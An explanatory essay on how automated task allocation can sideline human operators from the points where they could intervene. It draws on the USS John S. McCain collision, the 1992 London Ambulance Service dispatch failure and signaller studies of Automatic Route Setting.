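# How automated task allocation can move human operators away from the points where they can intervene

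## Intervention points and the systems that decide who is near them

Task allocation means deciding which person or machine does which task, where and when. It includes dispatch, routing, scheduling and merging posts. These decisions also determine who is watching a running system and who could reach its controls if something went wrong. An *intervention point* is a place, screen, command or procedural step where a person can stop, correct or redirect a running system. *Sidelining* is a change in task allocation that leaves a person's formal authority over an intervention point intact but removes the access, awareness or time they need to use it. The *allocator* is the supervisor, program or AI agent that makes the allocation decision. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with limited human direction.

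Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about parts of this problem for decades, mostly in connection with automation. Most of those parts arose within five minutes in a collision at sea in 2017.

### The USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering the Singapore Strait at about 20 knots, overtaking slower merchant ships. The helmsman was controlling both steering and throttles from a touch-screen console. At about 5:19, the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold course while adjusting speed, and ordered that he keep the steering while a sailor at the adjacent "lee helm" station took the throttles. Nobody had discussed such a split at the previous day's navigation briefing, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. But Singapore's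 Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, in *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), considered it normal for a captain in crowded water to assign a separate sailor to each control.

At 5:20:39 the steering also passed to the lee helm station, without any supervisor ordering it or knowing about it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in findings reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, concluded that a sailor had transferred the steering by accident, probably from the lee helm's own screen. Until then the helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to counter the current. The transfer centred the rudder, the ship began to swing left, and the helmsman's wheel had no effect. He reported a loss of steering.

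The US Navy later wrote that "steering was never physically lost," but the helmsman's report set off the emergency procedure for a real failure, in which sailors at a station in the stern take over the rudder. The captain also ordered the ship to slow down. The change of station had uncoupled the two throttles, so the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller shaft. The right one kept its old speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the bow further round. When the stern station took control, its console still held an order for 33 degrees of left rudder, which the sailor there had not checked. Just before 5:24, the tanker Alnic MC struck the destroyer's left side. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

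People ordered this reallocation and a computerised console carried it out. Because no scheduling program decided who should steer, the case is not evidence of how such programs allocate tasks. It does show that a person can completely lose a control that is still formally his by the captain's express order.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names the main causes in its title. It lists the steering mode, "backup manual", as a contributing cause. The captain had selected this mode at 4:36, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau explained that in this mode any other station could take the steering without the helm's acceptance. Journalists who built a replica of the console for ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that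 the Navy's technical manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust between two stations in backup mode.

An earlier and slower allocation decision may have mattered more than the order at 5:19. In narrow channels, the Navy uses a team called the Sea and Anchor Detail, which brings sailors with specialised ship-handling qualifications to the bridge. The captain had scheduled it for 6:00, about forty minutes after the ship entered the channel, against the advice of his navigator, operations officer and executive officer. He wanted the crew to have more rest, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. His timetable unintentionally kept the best-qualified people away from the wheel, and the lee helmsman on duty was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. The US Navy judged that a collision would have been unlikely if the captain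 had called the detail in good time.

### What a person needs at an intervention point

A person can use an intervention point only if she has access, authority, awareness, time and skill. *Access* means that she can reach the control and that it works from where she is. *Authority* is permission to use it. *Awareness* is knowing that the moment to intervene has come and which control will work. *Time* is how long she has before using the control would no longer help. *Skill* is the ability to use it correctly under pressure.

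The McCain's helmsman had authority throughout, but he had lost access at the wheel. The console also had an emergency-override-to-manual button, which the crew had the right to press. The NTSB found that if they had pressed it when the steering seemed to fail, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision. But the crew did not know which station had control of the steering, and did not know the console well enough to find out.

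About three minutes and nineteen seconds passed between the transfer and the impact, based on the Navy's log and the Singapore investigators' clock. According to the NTSB report, as relayed in the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the crew could still have avoided the tanker 30 seconds before impact. Pressing the button could therefore have worked for roughly two minutes and fifty seconds after the transfer.

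Operators can intervene only when all five conditions hold at once. Engineers draw such dependencies as fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a failure to everything that could cause it. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of automation for American controllers, gives a simple one for radar, in which the service fails if the antennas, the computers, the displays or the controller's attention fails. If each of the five conditions for intervention held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%. Real conditions are not independent (someone who has been away from a panel tends to lack awareness as well as access), and the Council urged great caution about reliability figures that include human beings. The calculation still shows how a control room can pass a separate check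 on each condition and have nobody able to act for a good part of the day.

### Awareness, and what automation does to it

The engineer Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. The helmsman correctly perceived that his wheel had stopped working, but he and everyone who heard him misunderstood why. In the confusion, the bridge team then failed to project their ship's path across the tanker's bow.

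People lose awareness more easily when a machine does the work. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is that people take over a task more slowly or less well after automation has been doing it, an effect that experiments have measured. *Automation*, a chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that users cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. Less active involvement may slow their responses in an emergency and, over the long term, reduce their skill.

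*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this happens. It considers chemical plants and similar processes in which a computer runs normal operation and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including the hardest ones.

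Bainbridge argued that manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be an inexperienced one when she has to take over. She is also likely to need unusual actions at that point, because something has gone wrong with the process. And she will lack what Bainbridge called working storage, the running picture of what the process is doing and is about to do. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture, but an operator who must take over from a computer at once has no time to do so.

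The operator also cannot avoid the difficulty by watching closely. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

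*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields, found that the ironies Bainbridge described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Bainbridge's operator is in difficulty even though she is still sitting at her panel, with access and authority. An allocator that sends her across the site adds distance to the difficulties she already has.

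An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something that its operator did not expect or cannot explain. The term comes from research on airliner cockpits, and *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) made it standard. Woods and Sarter (1998) traced such events to a gap between what the crew believes the automation is doing and what it is actually doing. They collected remarks that accompany these events, including "How did I get into this mode?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" An operator who asks the second question is already at the controls but does not know how to use them to intervene.

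The McCain's crew had a surprise of this kind, and the console made it harder to resolve. Anyone can see or feel the position of a mechanical lever, but a touch screen may show it as one small indicator among dozens. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reported that the NTSB preferred mechanical throttles for that reason, and the Navy decided to bring them back.

### Function allocation and its blind spot

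*Function allocation* is the choice, usually made during system design, of which functions to automate and which to leave to people. The traditional tool is the Fitts list, which assigns each function to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Bainbridge and several earlier writers thought this was no longer sufficient. The list treats each function separately, so it leaves out how the person and the computer will work together and how the person will keep the skill and motivation to do their part.

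Later writers replaced the either-or choice with degrees of automation. The National Research Council used a ten-level scale for decisions. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 5, it carries out a suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 7, the computer acts and then informs the human. At level 10, it acts without consulting or informing the human.

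The scale measures a person's influence over one decision but does not cover decisions about where that person will be when the next one comes up. The Council contrasted an automated instruction to a pilot, which is uncertain and risky because the pilot may be unable to comply, with an automated decision to hand an aircraft over to another controller, whose consequences it called easily predictable and of relatively low risk. That seems right for a single aircraft. Over an afternoon, though, the hand-offs determine how many aircraft each controller has on the screen, and therefore how much attention is left for one that strays. A dispatch program can operate at level 5, with a supervisor approving every assignment, and still leave a control room empty, even if each approval is reasonable on its own.

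### Why an allocator moves people away without meaning to

Most allocation software solves some version of a textbook problem. Giving job *j* to worker *i* has a cost *c*ᵢⱼ, made up of things like travel, wages and lateness. The program sets *x*ᵢⱼ to 1 if worker *i* gets job *j* and to 0 if not, and looks for the assignment with the smallest total Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ. Every job must have a worker, and no worker may be in two places at once. Many versions add a penalty for idle time.

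This formulation does not include standing by among the jobs *j*, so the total does not rise when nobody stands by, and it falls where idle time carries a penalty. The operator therefore leaves the panel even if no one wants her out of the way, because the sum does not account for her presence there.

In an invented example, a panel operator is busy for 5% of an eight-hour shift, or 24 minutes. Somebody must use the stop control at her panel within three minutes of an alarm. The scheduling software records her other 456 minutes as free and assigns her six field jobs. Each job takes twenty minutes and is ten minutes' walk away, so it keeps her away from the panel for forty minutes. Her recorded working time rises from 5% to 55% of the shift, and the maintenance backlog shrinks.

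On each trip, she could get back to the panel in time only during the first three minutes of the walk out and the last three minutes of the walk back. That left 34 minutes per trip, or 204 minutes over six trips, when she had full authority to stop the process but nobody could reach the panel in time. This was 42.5% of the shift. The share of time in which somebody could intervene, called the *intervention coverage*, was therefore 57.5%. If the alarm reached her by radio at the job site, she would arrive seven minutes late.

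Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on numbers that the software does not have. Suppose the field jobs save four hours of a technician's time at $60 an hour, or $240 a shift, and the plant needs the stop control once in a thousand shifts. The chance of needing it while she is out of reach is then 0.425 in a thousand per shift. The savings cover the expected loss only if a missed stop costs less than about $565,000 ($240 ÷ 0.000425). The monthly figures will show the $240 saving whatever a missed stop would cost. The assignment may well be right if the risk is a spoiled batch of paint, but it is badly wrong if the risk is a release of toxic gas.

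A planner could address this by entering "watch the panel" as a job that takes the whole shift. This works only if someone knows that watching is work and defends the entry when the next efficiency review finds an operator who touches her controls for 24 minutes a day. Software that estimates workloads from recorded activity would put her workload back at 5%. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) describes a related habit in the human factors profession, which tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability to remove or control, although few of its standard remedies would work without that variability. Planners may treat slack in a roster the same way.

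A better objection comes from Bainbridge's paper. If people cannot watch a quiet display for more than half an hour, keeping the operator in her chair gives her access and time but little awareness. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly she must act. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that a plant without one should not exist if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Where the process can safely be left for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. In between, practised responses can "buy time" if operators rehearse them often on a good simulator. The three-minute stop control belongs in that middle range. The operator does not need a detailed understanding of the process to use it, but she must hear the alarm, know the drill and be close by. An allocator can do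 the most damage in this range, because a few minutes' walk determines whether she reaches the control in time.

Supervisors can overrule an allocator. Bainbridge quoted a 1972 observation that people seemed willing to let the computer take most of the responsibility for assignments when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If that pattern is general, the software assigns people during quiet hours, and a supervisor takes over its assignments at the busiest moment, with little recent practice at making them.

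### Four routes to the same effect

**Sending the person elsewhere**, as in the panel operator's case, takes away access and time, and usually awareness soon after. It is also the easiest to detect, because anyone can compare the walking time with the deadline, and the operator knows she has left.

**Merging posts** leaves the operator in place but gives her a second job. She can still reach every control, but her attention runs short. On the McCain, one sailor was both steering and managing speed before the captain gave the order. The new console was supposed to save money by needing fewer sailors to steer safely, according to the ProPublica investigation that gCaptain republished. The captain's order was an attempt to separate the two jobs when other vessels were close by and there was no room for a mistake.

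**Filtering what reaches the operator** can keep her from intervening even when her location and workload stay the same. The National Research Council described automation that selects which items an operator should view, and that delivers information to some users while withholding it from others to whom it seems irrelevant. Some filtering is unavoidable because, as Bainbridge had already warned, a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps. But if an operator's screen omits the early signs of trouble, she has no reason to use her controls even though they work, and unlike the operator out in the field, she cannot tell that anything has changed.

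**The control itself can be transferred**, as happened to the McCain's helmsman. He was at his post and paying attention, but his wheel no longer moved the rudder. Software makes such transfers easy because the link between wheel and rudder becomes a setting that another station can change. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a lesson for crews, attributes the McCain's turn to confusion about "who had control of what". Someone who loses a control this way may mistake the transfer for a breakdown and start the wrong emergency procedure, as the McCain's crew did. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this console stay in computer-assisted steering except in an emergency, and that the Navy write procedures for transferring steering and thrust among all bridge stations.

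## Automatic ambulance dispatch in London, 1992

On the McCain, people decided who would do each job, and a console carried out their decisions. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service introduced a computer-aided dispatch system that itself chose which ambulance to send to an emergency, in a city of 6.8 million residents. Managers abandoned fully automatic operation on the afternoon of the second day. The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written by the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator.

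### The control room before go-live

The service had long dispatched ambulances on paper. A call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague checked for duplicates and passed the form to the "resource allocator" for the north-east, north-west or south of London. The allocator chose an ambulance using an "activation box", which held a form for each vehicle showing its last known position and status. The radio operator updated those forms from crews' reports. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station, or the radio operator called the crew. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole sequence.

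Nobody who gave evidence to the inquiry wanted to keep the manual system. Finding an address could take a long time, spotting duplicate calls depended on memory, and instructions to crews had to wait for the radio at busy times. When a caller rang back to ask where the ambulance was, the call-taker often had to get up and ask the resource allocator.

Managers wanted to automate nearly all of the dispatch process at once, which no British emergency service had tried. Radio equipment would transmit each ambulance's position, and crews would press buttons on a terminal in the cab to report their status. The program would propose the nearest free ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could send it without involving anyone else. Resource allocators would handle only the remaining calls.

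The software was not ready by its deadline of 8 January 1992, so the service introduced it piecemeal. By the autumn the control room was half manual. Call-takers typed in the call details, and printers produced paper copies. Each of the three divisions had a resource allocator working with a radio operator and a dispatcher. These staff could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override the program's choice of ambulance.

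Status reports arrived late or not at all, the radio had black spots, and crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the dispatch program had allocated. Until October, an error in a formula also made the program fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. A radio operator who heard where a crew was could tell the resource allocator, who could change the allocation. This exchange gave staff a chance to intervene, although no one had designed it for that purpose.

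### What changed on 26 October

At 7:00 on Monday 26 October, the service began to use the system as its managers had originally intended. The changes, as the South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry listed them, were mostly to the way people worked:

| | Before 26 October | From 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Printed copies and activation boxes backed up the screens | Screens only |
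| Room | Resource allocators worked with radio operators and dispatchers | A new layout, with resource allocators separated from radio operators and from "exception rectifiers", who dealt with the program's error messages |
| Area | Three divisions | One London-wide pool of ambulances |
| Choice of ambulance | Staff could override the program's proposals | Staff used only the program's proposals |
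| Who allocated | Resource allocators | Some call-takers too, if an ambulance was less than 11 minutes away |
| Types of call | Allocated by division | Separate resource allocators for 999 calls, doctors' urgent calls and patient transport |

The service also installed more terminals and radio screens. But the inquiry team found that the computer system itself worked the same way before and during the two days of failure. Staff now sat in unfamiliar places, without paper, and were less able to work with the colleagues they had solved problems with before.

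Only some of this was sidelining. The rule that staff must use the program's proposals took away part of their formal authority to choose an ambulance. They were still responsible for correcting records and clearing error messages, but they lost much of what they needed to do it. Managers, not the program, moved the desks and withdrew the paper, because the design assumed that the program would have nearly perfect information and that there would be little to correct.

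### How the errors multiplied

The program expected each ambulance to pass through a fixed sequence of statuses, which the screens showed as amber, red and green. If a button press went missing, the program recorded the wrong status for that ambulance. Early on Monday there were few calls and staff coped. As incidents increased, so did the wrong records, and resource allocators were less able to spot them in the new room.

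When its records were wrong, the program sent two ambulances to one incident, passed over the closest one, or treated free ambulances as busy, which left fewer to allocate. Calls that an ambulance had already dealt with went back on the waiting list if statuses arrived out of order. The program also produced an "exception message" whenever something did not fit, and messages that nobody dealt with generated further messages.

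The lists soon grew longer than the screens, and the oldest entries scrolled off the top. At one stage the summaries of waiting calls arrived so fast that resource allocators lost time trying to keep them in view. The long queues slowed the computer, so someone cleared the exception message queue to speed the computer up. This probably increased the number of calls with no ambulance on the way. The inquiry team thought staff would arguably have missed fewer messages on paper.

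Attempts to fix problems could make the shortage worse. When a resource allocator clicked on an ambulance, its status changed so that no one else could allocate it, and it stayed out of the pool while she tried to contact the crew. As the available ambulances got further away, the program also took longer to calculate its proposals.

Patients who were still waiting rang again. There were too few call-takers for the extra calls, and the average ringing time peaked at around ten minutes on 26 October. Crews arrived late and faced angry members of the public. Frustration may have led more crews to press the buttons in the wrong order or to send a different vehicle, which gave the program still more wrong records.

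The clearest evidence about intervention concerns the radio. In the previous month, frustrated crews had crowded out data messages with voice calls. On 26 October they were under instructions to keep voice contact to a minimum, and more data messages reached ambulances, as intended. But crews and the control room spoke so little that wrong and duplicate allocations went uncorrected, and the inquiry team concluded that this cancelled out the benefit.

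A simple model shows why the same software could be tolerable one week and unmanageable the next. Let *B* be the backlog of uncorrected errors, *e* the new errors per hour, *c* the number staff can correct per hour, and *r* the further errors that each uncorrected one causes per hour. Then

*B*(next hour) = *B* + *e* + *rB* − *c*

The service received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day, or about 60 an hour. The other numbers in this example are invented. If 15% of calls produce a wrong record, there are 9 new wrong records an hour, and staff who can correct 12 an hour never have a backlog. If a new layout cuts that to 6 an hour, and each uncorrected record causes an average of 0.5 more every hour, the backlog is 3 after one hour, 14 after three and 148 after eight. If uncorrected records caused no further errors, the backlog after eight hours would be only 24. With half as many calls, correcting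 6 an hour would still be enough, which fits the quiet start on Monday morning.

Demand did not trigger the failure. On each of the two days, the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for October. After allowing for the extra repeat calls, the inquiry team put the number of calls at only 6% above average. Two days after the failure began, Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley told Parliament that there had been too many calls. When the report came out, she said that this was "not strictly accurate", according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates.

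The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer "did not fail in a technical sense". It was sometimes unacceptably slow, but overall it worked as designed, and the design had fatal flaws. Changes in the control room had made it "extremely difficult for staff to intervene and correct the system".

### The crash of 4 November

Many accounts conflate these two days with a software crash the following week. On the afternoon of 27 October, the control room returned to its half-manual arrangement, with extra call-takers on each shift. This worked reasonably well until shortly after 2:00 on 4 November, when the system slowed down and locked up. Restarting the workstations did not help.

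This time the software did fail. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used up a little of the file server's memory every time an ambulance was sent out, and by 4 November none was left. A second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up that fallback only for the full paperless system, and nobody had tested what would happen if the server failed while the control room was using printers.

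Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure that they had accounted for every call, and then dispatched by paper, telephone and radio. Disruption was minimal, so the total loss of the computer did much less harm than its continued operation had done the week before. This was partly because few people call an ambulance at two on a Wednesday morning. Staff had also been working with printed slips all week, and they knew at once that the computer had stopped, whereas on 26 October the screens had kept showing allocations, many of them wrong.

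### Other explanations

The inquiry team found so much wrong with the project that it can support almost any explanation of the failure.

Untested software is the most obvious explanation for the failure. The supplier was a small company with no experience of comparable systems, and its consortium's bid of £937,463 was about £700,000 below the next. Managers told bidders that the deadline was not negotiable, although consultants had advised allowing 19 months even for a ready-made package. Nobody tested the whole system together. Of the 1,513 problem reports filed by 26 October, 81 were still open. Two were in a category that the service defined as preventing operational use until fixed, 44 would lead to poorer service for patients, and 35 were minor. One of the two serious faults was in the decoding of status messages from ambulances, so it fed wrong records directly into the program.

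However, these faults also existed in the weeks when the half-manual arrangement was coping. Staff could at first correct a poor program, then they could not, and the service recovered when they went back to the old arrangement. This comparison is the best evidence that the arrangement of work mattered, but it is not a clean experiment, because extra call-takers came in at the same time as the old arrangement returned, and the earlier half-manual period had been only a partial success. The program had also never before had to allocate ambulances for the whole of London without human checks, so some of its weaknesses may have appeared only under that load.

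Training was poor. Much of it took place well before the original January deadline, and staff had forgotten some of it by the time they needed it. The service trained control-room staff and ambulance crews separately, so each group had little idea how its mistakes affected the other. Better training would have reduced wrong status reports and helped staff clear exceptions faster, but it would not have given resource allocators back their printed slips.

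The shortage of call-takers explains part of the ringing time, and the service soon fixed the problem. Bottomley said in the debate recorded in Hansard that the average was down to six seconds by February 1993. But answering calls faster would not have given the program accurate ambulance locations.

Managers repeatedly attributed the system's problems to deliberate misuse by ambulance crews, with whom relations had been bad since a national pay dispute that ended in 1990. According to the opposition MP David Blunkett, a junior health minister told MPs five days before the collapse that the problem was "behavioural" and not technical. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found no direct evidence of misuse, though it inferred from circumstantial evidence that some crews probably did try to confuse the system. It considered this likely to have been no greater a problem than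 faulty transmission, and concluded that a system in that state would probably not have succeeded even with the best industrial relations.

Managers also disagreed with crews and stations about who should choose the ambulance. Crews and stations were used to deciding this themselves, and managers expected the computer to end a practice they thought outmoded. The inquiry team called this expectation "misguided or naive". Stations continued to send vehicles other than the ones the computer chose, and the program recorded the wrong ones. But local discretion was also useful, because when the half-manual arrangement returned, staff found the best ambulance by contacting the station nearest the incident, where people could see which vehicles were there.

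In the model, bad software, poor training and resentful crews all raised *e*, the rate at which errors arose, and the reorganised control room lowered *c*, the rate at which staff could correct them. A lower *e* or a higher *c* could have prevented the runaway. With the invented figures, six corrections an hour would have been enough if 10% of calls had produced a wrong record instead of 15%. The inquiry did not measure either rate, so nobody can say which contributed more. It is fair to conclude that the managers removed the means of correcting errors when they knew there were many to correct.

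### The claim of twenty deaths

The failure is often said to have killed about 20 people. The security researcher Ross Anderson repeated the figure in *Safety failure* (1998), a widely available text on medical computing, writing that the collapse "is believed to have led to the loss of about 20 lives". He also wrote that the system could not cope with the volume of calls, which is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's figures on demand.

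The number came from press coverage at the time. A trade union also issued a document stating that the untested computer had directly led to deaths. Only a coroner's court can determine whether a late ambulance may have caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991, and none had found the service to blame for a patient's death, according to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority report. The inquiry team asked every media outlet that had run such stories to make this clear.

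The delays may still have harmed patients. The report came out four months after the failure, and a coroner may be unable to tell whether a patient would have lived if help had come sooner. The inquiry team accepted that late ambulances had added to people's distress. The figure of 20 is an allegation that no coroner had upheld by the time of the report, so it should not appear as a death toll.

### How computer dispatch came back

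The inquiry team still thought the principles of the system were sound, and recommended reintroducing it in stages over up to four years. Computerised call-taking would come first, with printed slips for the resource allocators. Next, allocators would get reliable information about vehicles on screen but would still decide for themselves which ambulance to send. They would give their instructions over an open radio channel, so that a crew about to become free nearby could offer to go. In the last stage, the program would propose which ambulance to send, at first only as a suggestion. Call-takers would send ambulances themselves only when everyone had complete confidence in the proposals.

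The team doubted the value of a single London-wide pool. It thought human operators were unlikely to be able to control more than a division, given how many vehicles there were and how large an area they covered.

Going back to paper had become harder. *The Golden Circle*, McGrath's study of the recovery based on interviews and observation, reports that the service had removed the conveyor belts when it installed the computers, so it had to employ people to carry slips across the room. Manual dispatch was not safe either. In June 1994 an eleven-year-old girl, Nasima Begum, died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second inquiry criticised weak management, badly distributed staff and an almost complete lack of modern technology.

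The service built its next system, which covered only call-taking, with a group of control-room staff that deliberately included some sceptics. Staff had the launch moved from December 1995 to January 1996 so that they would not have to use an unfamiliar system on New Year's Eve, the busiest night of the year. Ambulances reached an average of 74% of emergencies within 14 minutes in 1995, and 91% in the last quarter of 1996. New rosters and extra money probably account for some of the improvement. McGrath found that at the end of 2001 people still allocated the ambulances, largely by hand.

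By then the control room looked much like the one managers had broken up in 1992. Wong and Blandford (2001), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Emergency Ambulance Command and Control*, described seven desks, one for each sector of London, each staffed by a controller, a radio operator and one or two telephone dispatchers. The computer passed calls to the right desk, where the controller printed each one as a ticket and put it in a metal box with a slot for every ambulance. A ticket with its back to the controller meant the crew had finished and was returning to its station. In interviews about major incidents, staff described building "a picture in your head" from callers' conflicting reports. With this arrangement the service handled 3,200 to 3,800 emergency calls a day, more than twice as many as in 1992.

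Automatic dispatch eventually returned. Digital Health's *LAS system crashes again* (2009) reported that by March 2009 the system alerted the nearest ambulance by itself. When it failed for almost two hours on a busy Saturday night, staff used radios and maps to locate the crews.

The service tried to replace that system on 8 June 2011 but had to use pen and paper before restoring the old one. Some patients waited more than three hours. Investigators found there were no procedures for a critical system failure, according to Digital Health's *LAS plans for IT go-live and failure* (2012). Before the second attempt, the service planned four live runs, each longer than the last. It switched over at 3:00 on 28 March 2012 after three successful live tests, Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reported.

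The new system also failed, at 0:30 on New Year's Day 2017. This time staff were regularly trained in a paper procedure and switched to it. But the service usually receives more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. on that night, compared with 700 to 800 on an ordinary one, and the paper system could not keep up. Other emergency services answered 494 of the calls. The computer was running again within 90 minutes, but entering the paper records and getting back to normal took another four hours, according to the London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017).

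In April 2017 the service deliberately took the system down overnight and worked on paper until 13:30, with no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. The same procedure therefore gave staff enough time on an ordinary night but too little on the busiest one. The London Ambulance Service review recommended regular refresher training for ambulance crews as well as control-room staff, because control-room staff working on paper depend on what the crews tell them.

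## Automatic train routing and the experiments on operator awareness

After 1992, London's dispatchers went back to choosing ambulances themselves. Nobody measured how well they could follow their ambulances with the computer and without it. On British railways, software has chosen routes for trains for decades while a signaller watches on a screen. Railway researchers have come closer to making such a comparison, because experienced signallers can control the same stretch of track with the software on, partly on or off.

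### How Automatic Route Setting works

A signaller authorises trains to move and keeps them apart. Under normal rules, only one train may occupy a section of track at a time. To send a train through a junction, the signaller sets a route, which moves the points and clears the signals. A separate system called the interlocking blocks any route that conflicts with one already set. Interlockings date from the 1800s and are now mostly software, but they do the same job. Because of them, a badly chosen route normally delays trains by minutes rather than causing deaths.

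Automatic Route Setting (ARS) followed the move to screen-based signalling in the 1980s. It reads the timetable for every train in its area, compares the trains' positions and delays, and sets a route for each one as it approaches. If two trains need the same junction, its algorithms determine which goes first. ARS is at about level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, meaning that the computer acts and the human finds out afterwards.

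ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict it from experience. If they dislike the route they expect, they have to act before ARS sets it, either by setting a route themselves or by disabling ARS over part of the track. They can also switch ARS off altogether, but they rarely do except in extreme disruption.

Signallers have found another way to intervene in ARS that the designers did not intend. They use "reminders", which are markers placed on a signal or a piece of track on the screen so that nobody can set a route over it. Reminders are meant to protect closed track, but signallers also use them to block routes so that ARS sends trains the way they want.

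Signallers need such methods most when trains are running badly. The algorithms do not cover every circumstance, and the timetable has changed since engineers wrote them. Earlier interviews with signallers suggested that ARS had reduced their physical work but may have added mental work, because they now had to anticipate the program as well as the trains.

### Six signallers in a simulator

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested this on the training simulator of a large London signal box. Their six participants were all men who had worked at the box for at least five years. Staff shortages there made it very hard to recruit more.

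Each man ran the same half-hour of timetable three times, in varying order. In one run, ARS did the routing. In another, he had "auto-routes", a simpler aid that sends every train arriving at a given point along the same path until the signaller cancels it. In the third, he set every route by hand. After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to route trains around it for the remaining 15 minutes. Every two minutes he rated his workload aloud on a nine-point scale, while an observer recorded what he was doing.

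| | ARS | Auto-routes | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean workload before the closure (1 to 9) | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Mean workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
| Performance against the timetable, whole run | 84.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Passive monitoring, seconds per 15 minutes | 365 | 236 | 22 |
| Using the trackerball, seconds per 15 minutes | 108 | 185 | 389 |
| Placing reminders, seconds per 15 minutes | 13.8 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

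ARS produced the best average score and the least variation between signallers. Both kinds of automation did significantly better than manual routing. The difference between ARS and auto-routes was not significant, and two of the six men scored higher with auto-routes.

Workload was lowest with ARS throughout, but it slightly more than doubled when the platform closed, compared with rises of about a third with auto-routes and a quarter with manual routing. Balfe and colleagues thought this was because the signallers suddenly had to get involved in work that ARS had been doing, and had to take in more information to catch up. Human factors researchers call automation "clumsy" if it helps most when there is little to do.

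The figure after the closure is a better basis for drawing up a roster than the usual rating, though it comes from a single closed platform. On most days signallers report 1.77 on a nine-point scale, and a planner who saw only that rating might reasonably conclude that each could look after more track.

"Passive monitoring" means sitting back while looking at the screens. Signallers spent about 41% of their time this way with ARS and about 2% with manual routing. Individuals differed widely with ARS, where the standard deviation was 273 seconds on a mean of 365. When the platform closed, the signallers using ARS sat up, and their active monitoring rose to about the level of the other two conditions. They also spent several times longer placing reminders than in the other runs, although the closed platform needed protecting in all three.

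None of this measures situation awareness, since a signaller who sits back may be fully aware of the trains or not aware of them at all. Balfe and colleagues left situation awareness out mainly because rail signalling had no validated tool for measuring it, and they thought researchers first had to establish what a signaller needs to be aware of.

The signallers also did not have to notice the closure, which is the hardest part of taking over, because a researcher told them about it. ARS kept working in the rest of the area. The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so nobody knows whether the men handled the closed platform better or worse after using ARS than after working by hand. The half-hour sessions were also short for people who usually work for several hours. The experiment does establish, with six people, that becoming involved again takes effort, and that it takes more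 effort when the software had been doing more.

### Signallers at their own desks

The same three researchers also watched signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They observed 21 men in 24 sessions, each from 4:30 to 6:00 in the afternoon, and noted every five seconds what each man was doing.

On average the signallers spent 48% of the time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% in "quiet time", when they did nothing connected with signalling. They spent the rest on planning, phone calls and, in one centre, the cameras at level crossings. Across all the sessions, monitoring ranged from 16% to 73% of the time and quiet time from 4% to 66%. Some of this variation reflects differences between workstations, but people at the same desk, at the same time of day and with nearly the same trains, also differed considerably, and one signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

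No signaller stayed away from his desk for longer than 2 minutes 55 seconds. In the invented example of the panel operator with a three-minute stop control, that would have kept intervention coverage at 100% if the walk back was short. As far as the observations show, nobody had set the signallers a time limit. They seem to have kept their absences short because they thought knowing what was going on was part of the job, and because nobody was sending them to do field work.

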